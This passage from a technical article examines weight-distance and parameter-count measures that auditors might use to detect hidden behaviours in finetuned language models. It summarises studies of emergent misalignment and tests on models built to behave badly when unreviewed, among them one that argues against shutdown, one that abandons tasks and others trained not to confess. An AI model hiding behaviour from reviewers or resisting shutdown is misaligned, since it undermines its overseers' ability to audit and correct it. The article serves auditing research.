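*Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, which Bernstein also co-wrote, proposes a different way to combine layers. It argues that the earlier distance covers only plain stacks of layers and that the Frobenius norm scales badly with a network's width.

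A low-rank finetune can look smaller in a wider model when it is measured by the Frobenius norm relative to the original weights, even if its greatest effect on the layer's output is the same. For example, a random 1000 × 1000 matrix with entries of typical size 0.032 has a Frobenius norm of 31.6 and a spectral norm of about 2. A rank-one change whose Frobenius and spectral norms are both 1 is 3.2% of this matrix by the Frobenius norm and 50% by the spectral norm. In a random 4000 × 4000 matrix with entries half as large, the spectral norm is still about 2, so the same change is still 50% by the spectral norm, but it is only 1.6% by the Frobenius norm.

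The modular norm measures the change to an ordinary matrix by its spectral norm, adjusted for the numbers of inputs and outputs. It then multiplies each layer's result by a constant and takes the maximum:

max(s₁‖ΔW₁‖, …, s_L‖ΔW_L‖).

The constants depend on the sensitivity of the later layers, which is the factor by which they can magnify a small change in their input. They also depend on a "mass" that the user gives each layer to set its share of the learning.

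Suppose a network has two layers of equal mass, and the later one has a sensitivity of 2. Each layer's constant includes a factor of 2 because the layer has half the total mass. The earlier layer's constant also includes the later layer's sensitivity, so the constants are 4 for the earlier layer and 2 for the later one. If the earlier layer's change has a norm of 0.01 and the later layer's has a norm of 0.03, the modular norm is 0.06, the larger of 4 × 0.01 and 2 × 0.03. Under the method's assumptions, each layer's change can move the network's output by at most half the modular norm, or 0.03, to a first approximation.

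The modular norm is a true norm, and so gives a metric, as long as every layer with weights has a positive mass. Under this norm, depth need not cause exponential growth. Large and colleagues analyse networks with skip connections in which each of L blocks contributes 1/L of the signal at its step. Curvature determines how quickly the linear approximation fails, and their upper bound on it does not grow with the number of blocks.

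"Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm" used the modular norm to set the size of training steps. The learning rate that worked best for a small GPT-style model was also close to the best for wider and deeper ones. This suggests that steps of equal modular length have similar effects in networks of different sizes, and an auditor needs this kind of comparability. But the networks shared a design and training data, and a single training step moves the weights much less than a complete finetune does.

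The guarantees also require each layer to be "well-normed", meaning that its assigned norm and sensitivity actually limit how much its output can change. A matrix layer meets this condition when its weights have a small enough spectral norm. Large and colleagues initialized their networks to meet the condition but did not enforce it during training. An auditor could not assume that a commercial language model meets it, and would have to check or accept a rough estimate.

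### How far finetuning moves the weights

Researchers have long assumed that finetuning moves weights only a short way. *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model* (Fu, So and Collier, 2023) relies on Radiya-Dixit and Wang's 2020 finding that finetuned weights lie very close to pretrained ones. It uses this finding to justify a quadratic approximation of the loss function, and then bounds how much the finetuned weights would shift if one training example were removed. The bound grows in proportion to the square root of the distance between the starting weights and the best ones.

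Recent measurements on larger models mostly give relative changes below 1%. *Altair-Nidhogg* and *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* report changes between 0.44% and 0.60%. The kind of training matters considerably, and reinforcement learning tends to move the weights less than supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers.

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on two Qwen2.5 models, using equal amounts of data and equal numbers of training steps. They divided the sum of the absolute changes to all the parameters by the summed sizes of the original and finetuned weights. That denominator counts the weights twice, so doubling the ratio gives the change relative to the original weights alone.

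On this scale, reinforcement learning changed the 32-billion-parameter model by 0.29% and supervised finetuning changed it by 0.69%. For a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the figures were 0.27% and 1.9%. The two methods may improve a model by different amounts even with equal data and steps, so these figures do not measure how far each method has to move a model to teach it the same skill. They are also based on absolute rather than squared changes, so they are only roughly comparable with relative Frobenius norms.

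Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book on training language models by reinforcement learning, reports even smaller changes. Full finetuning moved the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model by about 0.1% of the length of its weight vector, and a LoRA adapter moved those of a 32-billion-parameter model by about 0.015%. The book prints percent signs after the overall ratios, which would make them a hundred times smaller, but the ratios for individual parts of the networks support the larger values. The changes were also small by the largest-entry norm, since no parameter in either run moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix.

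The 0.1% change still did serious damage. Verma trained the model on mathematics, but its score on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, fell from 0.458 to 0.222 in tests where it wrote out its reasoning before answering. A 14-billion-parameter model finetuned with LoRA scored 0.467, about the same as the original. Verma suggests this is because full finetuning altered the token input and output layers, which LoRA did not change, but the explanation is uncertain because the runs also differed in other ways. A rule that treated every change below 1% as harmless would have been wrong here.

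*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) also casts doubt on length as a guide to behaviour, using a larger set of finetunes. Across dozens of models trained with supervised finetuning or reinforcement learning, the size of the weight change did not consistently predict how much of their earlier ability the models lost. Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting at the same performance on the new task. The paper attributes this to training on the model's own outputs, which are already likely under the original model, so training pulls it less towards unfamiliar answers.

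### Narrow and general misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, gives a counterexample to the idea that narrow changes in behaviour require shorter moves than broad ones. If that idea held, a norm might still be useful to an auditor. The paper concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on harmful examples from one subject starts behaving badly on many others.

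To produce it, Soligo and colleagues had GPT-4o write ordinary questions on subjects such as medicine, along with subtly incorrect answers. They finetuned models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on such data, and all became broadly misaligned. Some generated text praising the superiority of AI or arguing that women should support male leaders, although the medical data covered neither subject.

The researchers wanted to know why the models did not just learn to give bad medical advice. In early runs with 6,000 medical examples, a finetuned model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not separate the two behaviours. When one example in six was bad, the model still became broadly misaligned, and with a smaller share it learned neither behaviour well.

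They obtained a narrow version by adding a penalty to the training error:

error on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects.

The KL term penalises changes in the model's answers outside medicine, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

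With weaker penalties, some models answered the general questions well but became broadly misaligned when the researchers multiplied the learned weight change by a larger number. Training had apparently moved their weights in the direction that produces broad misalignment, but not far enough for it to appear.

With both versions available, Soligo and colleagues compared the lengths of the changes for three kinds of finetuning: a rank-1 LoRA adapter, a rank-32 LoRA adapter, and a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added to a layer's output. They applied each at the middle layer of a 48-layer model, multiplied the learned change by a range of factors, and measured the error on the bad medical advice at each length.

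The general version, which gives bad advice on everything, fit the medical examples with lower error than the narrow version, which gives bad advice only on medicine. The narrow version also usually needed a larger norm to reach its own lowest error.

The general version was also more stable. The researchers replaced each learned change x with

√(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y is as long as x, an ε of 0.6 keeps 0.8 of the original change and adds 0.6 of noise, leaving the total length the same. At every noise level, the error rose more for the narrow version. When they removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow version drifted back to the general one.

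Finally, they tested the changes on text like that used in the model's original training. When the two changes had the same norm, the general one affected the model's predictions more than the narrow one. They take this as a sign that the general direction already mattered to the original model. Finetunes on different subjects also converged on similar directions inside the network, with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. But they ran no experiments on the original training, so how the direction arose is unknown.

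The narrow version may have a higher error partly because it has to recognise medical questions, and even occasional failures can raise the average error considerably. Suppose it gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 on 95% of medical questions but fails to recognise the other 5%, where it gives a probability of 0.001. Its average error, measured by the negative logarithm of the probability, is 0.45. A model that always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.7 has an error of only 0.36. This explanation is a conjecture, and one reason to doubt it is that a capable model should seldom have trouble recognising a medical question.

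The choice between the Frobenius and spectral norms has little effect on the result, at least for the rank-1 adapter, because a rank-1 change has the same norm under both. If only one matrix changes, the layer-product distance reduces to the relative change in that matrix, so it would also put the two versions in the same order.

The breadth of a behaviour can be quite unrelated to its distance from the original weights, which is a problem for auditors. Suppose finetuning on a little bad medical advice turns a model broadly malicious after a short move. The short distance does not show that this model had been hiding malice, because every model that Soligo and colleagues tested reacted in much the same way. Conversely, a model trained to hide only bad medical advice might be closer to an openly malicious model than to one that openly gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves well.

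The general version's outputs moved farther from the original model's than the narrow version's did. In the early runs, its KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large, on both medical and general questions.

Other work gives some support to the claim that the narrow version is hard to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset, looking for a solution that fitted the data and left the model better behaved elsewhere. They found no strong example with a similar or lower training error. Such a solution may still exist, and the lengths that Soligo and colleagues measured are also only upper limits.

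Researchers agree less about how robust emergent misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is sensitive to superficial features of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely due to differences in answer length. After the researchers corrected for length, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and sizes, but considers why it generalises so broadly an open question.

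Soligo and colleagues caution that their measures of efficiency and stability lack a strong theoretical basis, and they have not tested whether these measures can predict how a new finetune will generalise.

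## Weights that differ while the function stays the same

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function, but the norm of the weight difference is nonzero for any two of them. For instance, the small network w₁w₂x returns 6x when (w₁, w₂) is (2, 3) and when it is (20, 0.3), although the two settings are 18.2 apart in Euclidean distance. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input. Some symmetries also change how far a model's weights are from weights that produce a given behaviour.

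### Exact symmetries in common networks

A hidden unit uses its input weights to compute a number and passes it on through its output weights. Swapping two units with their weights only changes the order of a sum. In the network v₁relu(w₁x) + v₂relu(w₂x), suppose (w₁, v₁) is (1, 2) and (w₂, v₂) is (3, 4). Swapping the units moves the parameter vector a distance of 4 but doesn't change the output. For a whole layer, a matrix P that reorders the units turns the input matrix W₁ into PW₁, the bias b into Pb and the output matrix W₂ into W₂Pᵀ. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such reorderings for a network with three layers of 512 units.

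Because relu(αz) equals α·relu(z) for any positive α, a developer can multiply a relu unit's input weights and bias by α and divide its output weights by α without changing the network's function. This gives a continuous range of equivalent weights. Many language models use other nonlinear functions. Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that this scaling fails for GELU, a smooth relative of relu. It still works on the linear side of SwiGLU layers, which multiply a gating signal by a second, linear signal.

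Attention lets a language model draw on earlier tokens. The score xW_Q(yW_K)ᵀ determines how strongly token x attends to token y, where W_Q is the query matrix and W_K is the key matrix. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_QM and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every score unchanged. If queries and keys have 128 entries, M has 16,384 free numbers.

Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, allows fewer such changes. It places a rotation between the two matrices, turning pairs of coordinates by angles that depend on how far apart the tokens are. M cancels only if applying it before or after any of these rotations gives the same result. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that, outside exceptional cases, this leaves one rotation and one scaling for each pair of coordinates. That is 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. The value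 and output matrices, which carry the information that attention passes on, can still be changed as freely as before. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) adds that the freedom shrinks further when several attention heads share one set of keys. Doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix still leaves the function unchanged.

LoRA factors can also change without changing the function, since BA = (BG)(G⁻¹A) for any invertible G. In a rank-1 adapter with B = (1, 0, 2) and A = (0.1, 0.2, 0), multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 raises the combined length of the two factors from 2.2 to 22.4 but leaves their product unchanged, with a Frobenius norm of 0.5.

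### The toy model at other scales

Rescaling the weights can almost erase the measured difference between a model that hides a behaviour and one that lacks it. In the toy model, harm is v·relu(w·t − b), and the hiding model and the control differ only in v. Multiplying w and b by ten and dividing v by ten leaves both functions unchanged. The table gives each model's Euclidean distance to open behaviour, again defined as a harm of 0.5 without the trigger.

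| w | b | v, hiding model | v, control | Distance, hiding model | Distance, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.93 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 5.51 | 5.54 |

In the last row, b has to fall from 5 to below zero in both models, and that change accounts for nearly all of the distance. The control is therefore less than half a percent farther from the behaviour than the hiding model. In the first row, the hiding model's v is already so large that b has to fall only from 0.05 to −0.05, and the control is about ten times as far from the behaviour as the hiding model.

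Euclidean distance therefore depends both on what the model does and on how training happened to split size between layers, which doesn't affect the model's response to any prompt. Dividing the distance by the length of the original weights does not remove the effect of this split, because the distances in the last row then become 0.493 and 0.495.

If an auditor reorders the units of the original model and of every possible finetuned model in the same way, all the distances between them stay the same, and so does the distance to the behaviour. Rotations also preserve these distances, but scaling doesn't, because it stretches some directions and shrinks others. A distance gives equivalent models the same result if it stays the same when the symmetry is applied to both of the models being compared.

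### Sharpness and the choice of coordinates

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) used scaling to challenge a popular explanation of why trained networks do well on new data, which is that training finds flat minima, where the error stays low even if the weights move a little. Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, can be measured as the largest rise in error within a fixed Euclidean distance of the minimum. The distance to a behaviour instead fixes the change in behaviour and measures the shortest move that produces it. Both measures depend on what lies within a given radius.

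Suppose the network w₁w₂x should return 6 when x is 1, and the error is half the squared gap. At (2, 3), the error has a curvature of 9 along w₁ and 4 along w₂. At (20, 0.3), the network computes the same function, but the curvatures are 0.09 and 400. Dinh and colleagues prove that, in a relu network, any minimum with some curvature has an equivalent that is arbitrarily sharp. They also consider measures of flatness based on the error within a chosen radius of the minimum. They shrink the first layer until its length equals that radius and enlarge the second to compensate. The radius then includes the point where the first layer is zero and the output is constant. They argue that, without further context, these measures of flatness cannot explain why the flatter minima found in practice often generalise better, though they do not dispute that observation.

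A second argument is that the error surface changes shape when a developer describes the same network in different coordinates, for example by storing a weight vector as a length and a direction.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, replied that the inconsistency appears only when researchers change the coordinates without changing the metric to match. Suppose a weight w moves from 2 to 2.2, a distance of 0.2. In the coordinate u = 10w, it moves from 20 to 22, a difference of 2, which the metric for u should multiply by 1/10 to give 0.2 again. In general, if a matrix G defines squared length in the old coordinates and J is the Jacobian of the new coordinates with respect to the old, the matrix for the new coordinates is (J⁻¹)ᵀGJ⁻¹. Any metric gives consistent results under this rule, so consistency is no reason to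 prefer the Fisher matrix, which measures a weight change by its effect on the model's output probabilities, over another metric.

The reply does not settle the argument from symmetry, which Kristiadi and colleagues leave to future work. A symmetry connects two different points in the same space, while a change of coordinates only gives the same point a new description. If a developer explained that a file lists 10w, 10b and v/10, an auditor could convert the metric and recover the distances of 0.93 and 1.38. But the rescaled toy model is also a valid network in ordinary coordinates, where 5.51 and 5.54 are the correct Euclidean distances, so the auditor cannot tell from the weights alone which scale to treat as standard.

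### Normal forms

One remedy is to convert all models to a standard scale before measuring the distance between them. Kim does this by rescaling each pair of matrices until both have the same Frobenius norm, and proves that all scaled copies of a pair end up at the same point. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) instead normalises the weights of each ReLU unit and then compares matched units.

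Rescaling the toy model's input weights (w, b) to length 1 gives distances to open behaviour of 0.85 for the hiding model and 1.34 for the control, whatever the models' original scale. This takes little computation, but the choice of length is arbitrary. A length of 11.2 would be just as consistent and would return the distances to 5.51 and 5.54. Kim's convention also has a problem with the control, because no scaling can balance a zero matrix against a nonzero one. His procedure skips such pairs.

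The layer-product distance of Bernstein and colleagues divides the change in each matrix by that matrix's length, which also removes the effect of scaling whole matrices, as long as both models being compared use the same scale. If (w, b) counts as one matrix and v as another, the hiding model is 0.89 from open behaviour at every scale. But the control is infinitely far away, because any change from v = 0 is infinitely large relative to v. The distance is also unstable when a matrix is close to zero, and it does not remove the effect of scaling units separately.

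### The minimum over equivalent settings

Another remedy is to take the shortest distance over all equivalent copies of one model. For reorderings, this means finding the permutation π that minimises ‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖. This permutation pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other.

Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best pairing of units across more than two layers of weights is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their approximation finds the best order for one layer while holding the others fixed, then repeats this across the layers until nothing improves. Each step is a standard assignment problem, like matching workers to jobs, and the whole procedure generally takes seconds to a few minutes. It may miss the best order, so the resulting distance is an upper limit on the minimum. Ainsworth and colleagues wanted to average independently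 trained networks, and found that pairing the units first greatly reduced the rise in error along the straight line between the networks' weights.

For rotations, the minimum can have an exact formula. *Quotient Dynamics, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Positive Quadratic Networks* (2026) studies networks whose equivalent settings are matrices that differ by a rotation or reflection. If U and V are two such matrices, the squared minimum distance is

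‖U‖² + ‖V‖² − 2‖UᵀV‖*,

where the first two norms are Frobenius norms and the last is the sum of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions). The paper proves that this is a true metric between classes of equivalent settings.

This approach fails under scaling. Take the hiding model at (w, b, v) = (1, 0.5, 1) and an openly harmful one at (1, −0.5, 1). Multiplying w and b by α and dividing v by α in both models makes the distance between them α. Since α can be arbitrarily small, the minimum distance shrinks to zero even though the models behave differently. Holding the original fixed and searching only the copies of the finetuned model prevents this. But the distance to a behaviour already includes that search, since it considers every setting that shows the behaviour openly, and it still depends on the original's scale.

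### Path distances

In *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) avoid the search by measuring quantities that scaling cannot change. A path runs from an input or a bias to an output, and its value is the product of the weights along it. If scaling multiplies one weight on the path by α, it divides the next by α, so the path's value stays the same. The path distance between two networks is the sum of the absolute differences between their path values.

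The toy model has two paths, with values vw and −vb. At every scale, these values are (1, −0.5) for the hiding model and (0, 0) for the control. Open behaviour requires −vb to reach 0.5, so the hiding model has to move a path distance of 1 and the control 0.5.

The path distance solves the scaling problem but ranks the two models in the wrong order for an auditor. The hiding model's bias holds the harmful unit below zero, and finetuning has to undo that before the behaviour appears, whereas in the control there is nothing to undo. A distance that ignores irrelevant differences between weights is therefore not necessarily sensitive to hidden behaviour.

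The path distance does limit how much the outputs can differ. Gonon and colleagues prove that the difference is at most the path distance multiplied by the size of the largest input entry or by 1, whichever is greater. The proof requires that no weight change sign. Pruning (setting weights to zero) and sufficiently small training steps meet this condition, but moving the toy model's b from 0.5 to −0.5 does not.

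Computing the distance can also be difficult, because ten layers of 1,000 units have 10³⁰ routes through them. Two runs of a network are enough to compute it when every weight in one model is at least as large in absolute value as its counterpart in the other. For other finetunes, the same calculation gives only a lower limit on the distance. The method covers many image networks but does not cover attention, so an auditor cannot yet apply it to an ordinary language model.

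### When finetuning runs into these problems

However, a finetuned model starts from its original, so its units should still be in the same order, and the evidence supports this. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) paired the most similar units in two models and checked whether the pairing kept the original order. They compared 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture and correctly identified all 69 pairs of related models. The order was still recognisable in Llemma, which had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2.

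The ten finetunes of one model in *Altair-Nidhogg* lie between 6.51 and 7.84 from one another. Suppose the hidden units account for half of the squared length of the original weights, and different units have weights roughly at right angles. Shuffling the units would then move the model by about the full length of the original weights, which is about 200 times the distance between any two of the finetunes.

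Reordering becomes a problem when someone shuffles the units after finetuning, perhaps to disguise where a model came from. Zhu and colleagues developed a second test for this case that first matches units by their activity. Developers may also publish an equivalent copy for ordinary reasons. *GaugeQuant* (2026), for example, rotates value and output matrices without changing the function, to make a model easier to store at lower precision. An auditor has to align such a copy with the original before comparing them. Someone who does the finetuning can skip this step because they have the original and finetuned weights in the same order.

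Scale is harder to dismiss, although two finetunes of one model at least share the scale they inherit from the original. An auditor who compares a suspect with a control model may be comparing models that divide weight size between layers differently. Kim found that the query and key norms in some deep layers of Pythia 410M, a small open language model, came to differ by a factor of up to about six during training, while in Pythia 1B they stayed within about 4% of each other. Using control behaviours within a single model does not avoid the problem, because one behaviour may depend on units with large input weights and another on units with small ones.

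The scale of the weights also affects where finetuning takes a model. The training step that raised the small network's output from 6 to 7.36 started at (2, 3). At the equivalent weights (20, 0.3), the error has slopes of −0.6 and −40, so a step with the same target and learning rate leads to (20.03, 2.3) and an output of about 46. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step to its recent slopes, reduces this effect but does not remove it. Kim proves that no standard optimiser keeps equivalent models equivalent when both use the same learning rate.

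He tested this on GPT-2 774M by dividing the query matrices by eight and multiplying the key matrices by eight. He then finetuned the rescaled model, the released model and a balanced copy for 200 steps. On new text, the rescaled model's most likely token differed from the balanced copy's at 7.3% of positions, compared with 0.65% for the released model. When he balanced the rescaled and released models before finetuning, the two runs were identical. Ordinary imbalances may matter much less than this deliberate eightfold change. In a 101-million-parameter model that Kim trained without rescaling, the query and key norms ended up about 16% apart, and correcting this barely changed the model's accuracy.

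In LoRA, different pairs of adapter factors B and A can give the same product BA. An auditor can avoid part of this problem by measuring the product instead of the lengths of B and A. But *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) shows that most common optimisers produce different updates to the product from equivalent pairs of factors. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), plain gradient descent produces the same update from two pairs if they differ by a rotation, while Adam does so only if they differ by reordering and sign changes. Two auditors who train the same model on the same examples can therefore measure different distances if they set up their adapters differently.

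## Counting the parameters that change

An auditor can count how many parameters change instead of measuring how far they move. The Hamming distance between two parameter vectors is the number of entries in which they differ. For example, (2, 3) and (2.3, 3.2) are at distance 2, while (2, 3) and (2, 300) are at distance 1. The Hamming distance satisfies all three rules for a metric.

Counting clearly distinguishes the hiding model from the control in the rescaled toy model, where harm is v·relu(w·t − b) and Euclidean distance barely distinguished them. Changing b alone is enough to make the hiding model's harm open. The control needs changes to both v and b, because its v starts at zero. Rescaling the weights affects neither count, so the distances are 1 and 2 at every scale. But counting also ignores sizes that matter. If open behaviour meant a harm of 500 instead of 0.5, the distances would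 still be 1 and 2.

### Count, rank and coordinates

The count depends on whether one counts the entries of LoRA's matrices or the model weights they alter. LoRA adds sBA to a weight matrix, and each entry of B multiplies a whole row of A. In a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, changing one entry of B therefore alters all 4,096 weights in one row.

Suppose a developer trains a random 5% of the entries in a rank-16 adapter for this matrix, which is about 6,550 numbers. Each row of B has 16 entries, and the chance that all of them stay frozen is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. For the other 56% of rows, every weight in the corresponding row of the weight matrix changes, which alters about 9.4 million weights in total. The Hamming distance is therefore about 6,550 when counted over adapter entries and about 9.4 million when counted over the weight matrix.

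The rank of a weight difference is the number of linearly independent rows it contains. Like the count of changed parameters, rank defines a metric on matrices and ignores the size of the changes. Rotating the inputs or outputs of both matrices can change the count but doesn't change the rank.

The number of entries a finetune changes can be a poor guide to the rank of the change. A finetune that changes only the diagonal of a 4096 × 4096 matrix alters 0.024% of its entries, but the change can have full rank (4096). A rank-one change can alter all 16.8 million entries.

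### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning

Large language models show a milder version of the diagonal case. Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning makes changes of nearly full rank but leaves most parameters unchanged. In ten released models, between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters kept their old values after reinforcement learning. After supervised finetuning, only 6% to 15% did.

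They also tested whether the unchanged parameters mattered. They noted which parameters a full training run had changed, went back to the original model and repeated the run with all the others frozen. For both training methods they tried, the second model did at least as well as the first on every task, and no parameter differed between the two models by more than 0.0001.

The low counts depend heavily on how the computer stores numbers. Most language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits, so rounding erases any change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.03, that is about 0.00012. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) gives 0.000003 as a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning. At that rate, the weight would have to move in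 the same direction for about 40 steps before its stored value changed.

One study found that about 99% of parameters had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values didn't change. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small updates can add up until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 value. The number of changed parameters therefore grows with the number of steps as well as with the learning rate.

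In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted the changed parameters again with a test suited to bfloat16. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, but neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.001 are closer together than that, so their rule missed real changes to small weights. By the new count, 36% to 92% of parameters were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised finetuning. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity in reinforcement learning disappeared.

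Five reinforcement learning runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model tended to change the same weights, even though they used different data and methods. In the query matrix of one layer, 58% of the weights changed by at least one of two runs were changed by both, against 43% expected by chance. This overlap suggests that rounding does not explain everything. Which weights visibly change may reveal something about the original model, even though the number that change depends partly on how the weights are stored.

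The same accident can happen without reinforcement learning. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) first finetuned small models with weights stored in bfloat16, and 77% to 98% of the weights never changed. In later runs with 32-bit weights, at most about one weight in 100,000 stayed the same. An auditor who compares Hamming distances would have to check that both finetunes used the same number format and similar learning rates.

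### Measuring rank when every direction changes

Rank has a similar problem, because almost any full finetune changes every direction at least slightly. Researchers therefore use softer measures, which can give very different values for the same matrix. Suppose a change stretches one direction by 30 and each of 999 others by 1. Counting every direction stretched at least 1% as much as the largest gives 1,000. The stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, is 1,899/900, or about 2.1.

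Altaf found this pattern of a few strong directions and a long tail in real finetunes. In a supervised finetune of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the count of directions was 97% of the maximum, close to the 99.6% for random noise, but the stable rank was 4.5 times lower than for noise.

Neither measure is a good guide to what the model learned. Finetuning on instructions produced about the same stable rank as finetuning on Wikipedia or computer code, while finetuning on text with shuffled words produced the most concentrated change. One pair of released checkpoints had no common starting point, since the cosine similarity between their weights was zero, but their difference had almost the same stable rank as the change from finetuning.

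Some researchers compare the rank of the whole weight matrix before and after finetuning. This comparison can miss even a disastrous change. Altaf added random noise to a model's weights, matching the size of the change from a real finetune. The effective rank, another soft measure, barely changed, but accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 60% to 5%.

### Eliciting an ability with few parameters

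The counts so far describe changes that training made freely. Researchers can also limit the count in advance and see how much a model learns. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* does this by training randomly chosen parameters and freezing the rest. It measures the share of the performance gap that training recovers:

(score after limited training − original score) / (score after full finetuning − original score).

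Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the improvement from full finetuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For a model that scored 40% before finetuning and 80% after full finetuning, that would mean scores of up to 60% and about 78%.

The share recovered fits a logistic curve as the number of parameters grows, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. If the curve is logistic in the logarithm of the count and passes through 50% at 100 parameters and 95% at 10,000, it would give about 19% at 10 parameters and 81% at 1,000. The paper reports that the pattern holds across task types, model families and model sizes.

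So few parameters can hold very little new knowledge, so training probably mostly elicited abilities the models already had. The paper suggests that such counts might help distinguish elicitation from teaching. An auditor would also need to know how many parameters it takes to teach the model something new.

### Limited-parameter finetuning

Kane and colleagues turned the idea into a test for hidden behaviours, which they call limited-parameter finetuning. The auditor first collects a few hundred examples in which an assistant shows the suspected behaviour openly. The procedure then has four steps:

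1. Choose a random fraction p of the trainable parameters and freeze the rest.
2. Finetune the model on the examples, usually for 100 steps.
3. At regular intervals, usually every ten steps, have the model answer new prompts and have another language model score the answers for the behaviour.
4. Repeat this for several values of p, including 100%.

The result is a ratio that they call Recovered Elicitability:

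R = score after training a fraction p / score after training all the parameters.

If R is 1, the limited run brought out as much of the behaviour as the full run did. Dividing by the full run's score adjusts for some behaviours being harder to learn than others. The auditor then runs the same procedure on control models or control behaviours. Kane and colleagues predict that R will be higher at the end of training when the model was already hiding the behaviour.

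For the larger models, p is a fraction of the entries in a LoRA adapter. In the 4096 × 4096 example, 5% of the entries in a rank-16 adapter is equal to about 0.04% of the number of entries in the original matrix.

### Tests on models built to hide a behaviour

Kane and colleagues first built five test models from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Each behaved badly in one way when its instructions said that nobody would review its replies. One agreed with faulty reasoning, one left out obvious risks, one abandoned long tasks, one argued against being shut down, and one recommended tempting but short-sighted choices. Each had a control that was trained on the same kinds of instructions but always answered well.

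The ten prompt attacks that failed to separate these models from their controls may have been a weak test. Most prompted the model to explain its behavior. One began the model's reply with an admission that it skipped safety warnings and left the model to give the reason. The judge counted any admission, description or explanation of the bad habit as a leak, and an ordinary model can easily invent one.

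Limited-parameter finetuning did separate the test models from their controls. With 5% of the parameters trained on 450 open examples, every test model showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than its control did. The gap was widest when training covered 3% to 10% of the parameters for most behaviours, and 10% to 50% for the habit of abandoning tasks.

A second experiment used no control models and trained each of the five test models on each of the five behaviours. At 5%, every model except the one that abandoned tasks recovered nearly the full strength of its own hidden behaviour, but not of the other behaviours.

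Like the deceptive models of Clymer and colleagues, these test models had learned their bad behaviour from examples, so the result could partly reflect earlier practice at giving similar replies. The next test reduced this problem by using examples that only resembled the hidden behaviour. It used AuditBench, a suite of models that other researchers had built from Qwen3-14B and then trained not to confess.

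One AuditBench model, for example, expresses scepticism about specific AI laws. Its finetuning examples instead dismissed safety reviews inside companies and called for rapid deployment. Another model invents references when asked for sources on AI safety, and its finetuning examples added a wrong author to a reference the user had supplied. Kane and colleagues used 200 examples per behaviour and repeated training with five random seeds. All seven models they tested learned the related behaviour more readily than Qwen3-14B did, and the difference was clearest when they trained 10% to 20% of the adapter.

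They had screened 13 AuditBench models against preregistered criteria and kept the seven whose behaviour was pronounced. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. The six they dropped included one built to flatter users and one built to subtly favour Russian interests. The test may work less well on weak tendencies like these, which ordinary prompting is also more likely to miss.

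The comparison also doesn't control for the extra finetuning that the AuditBench models had and Qwen3-14B did not. That finetuning might have made the AuditBench models easier to push towards odd behaviour in general. Comparing them with models given the same amount of harmless finetuning would test this.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

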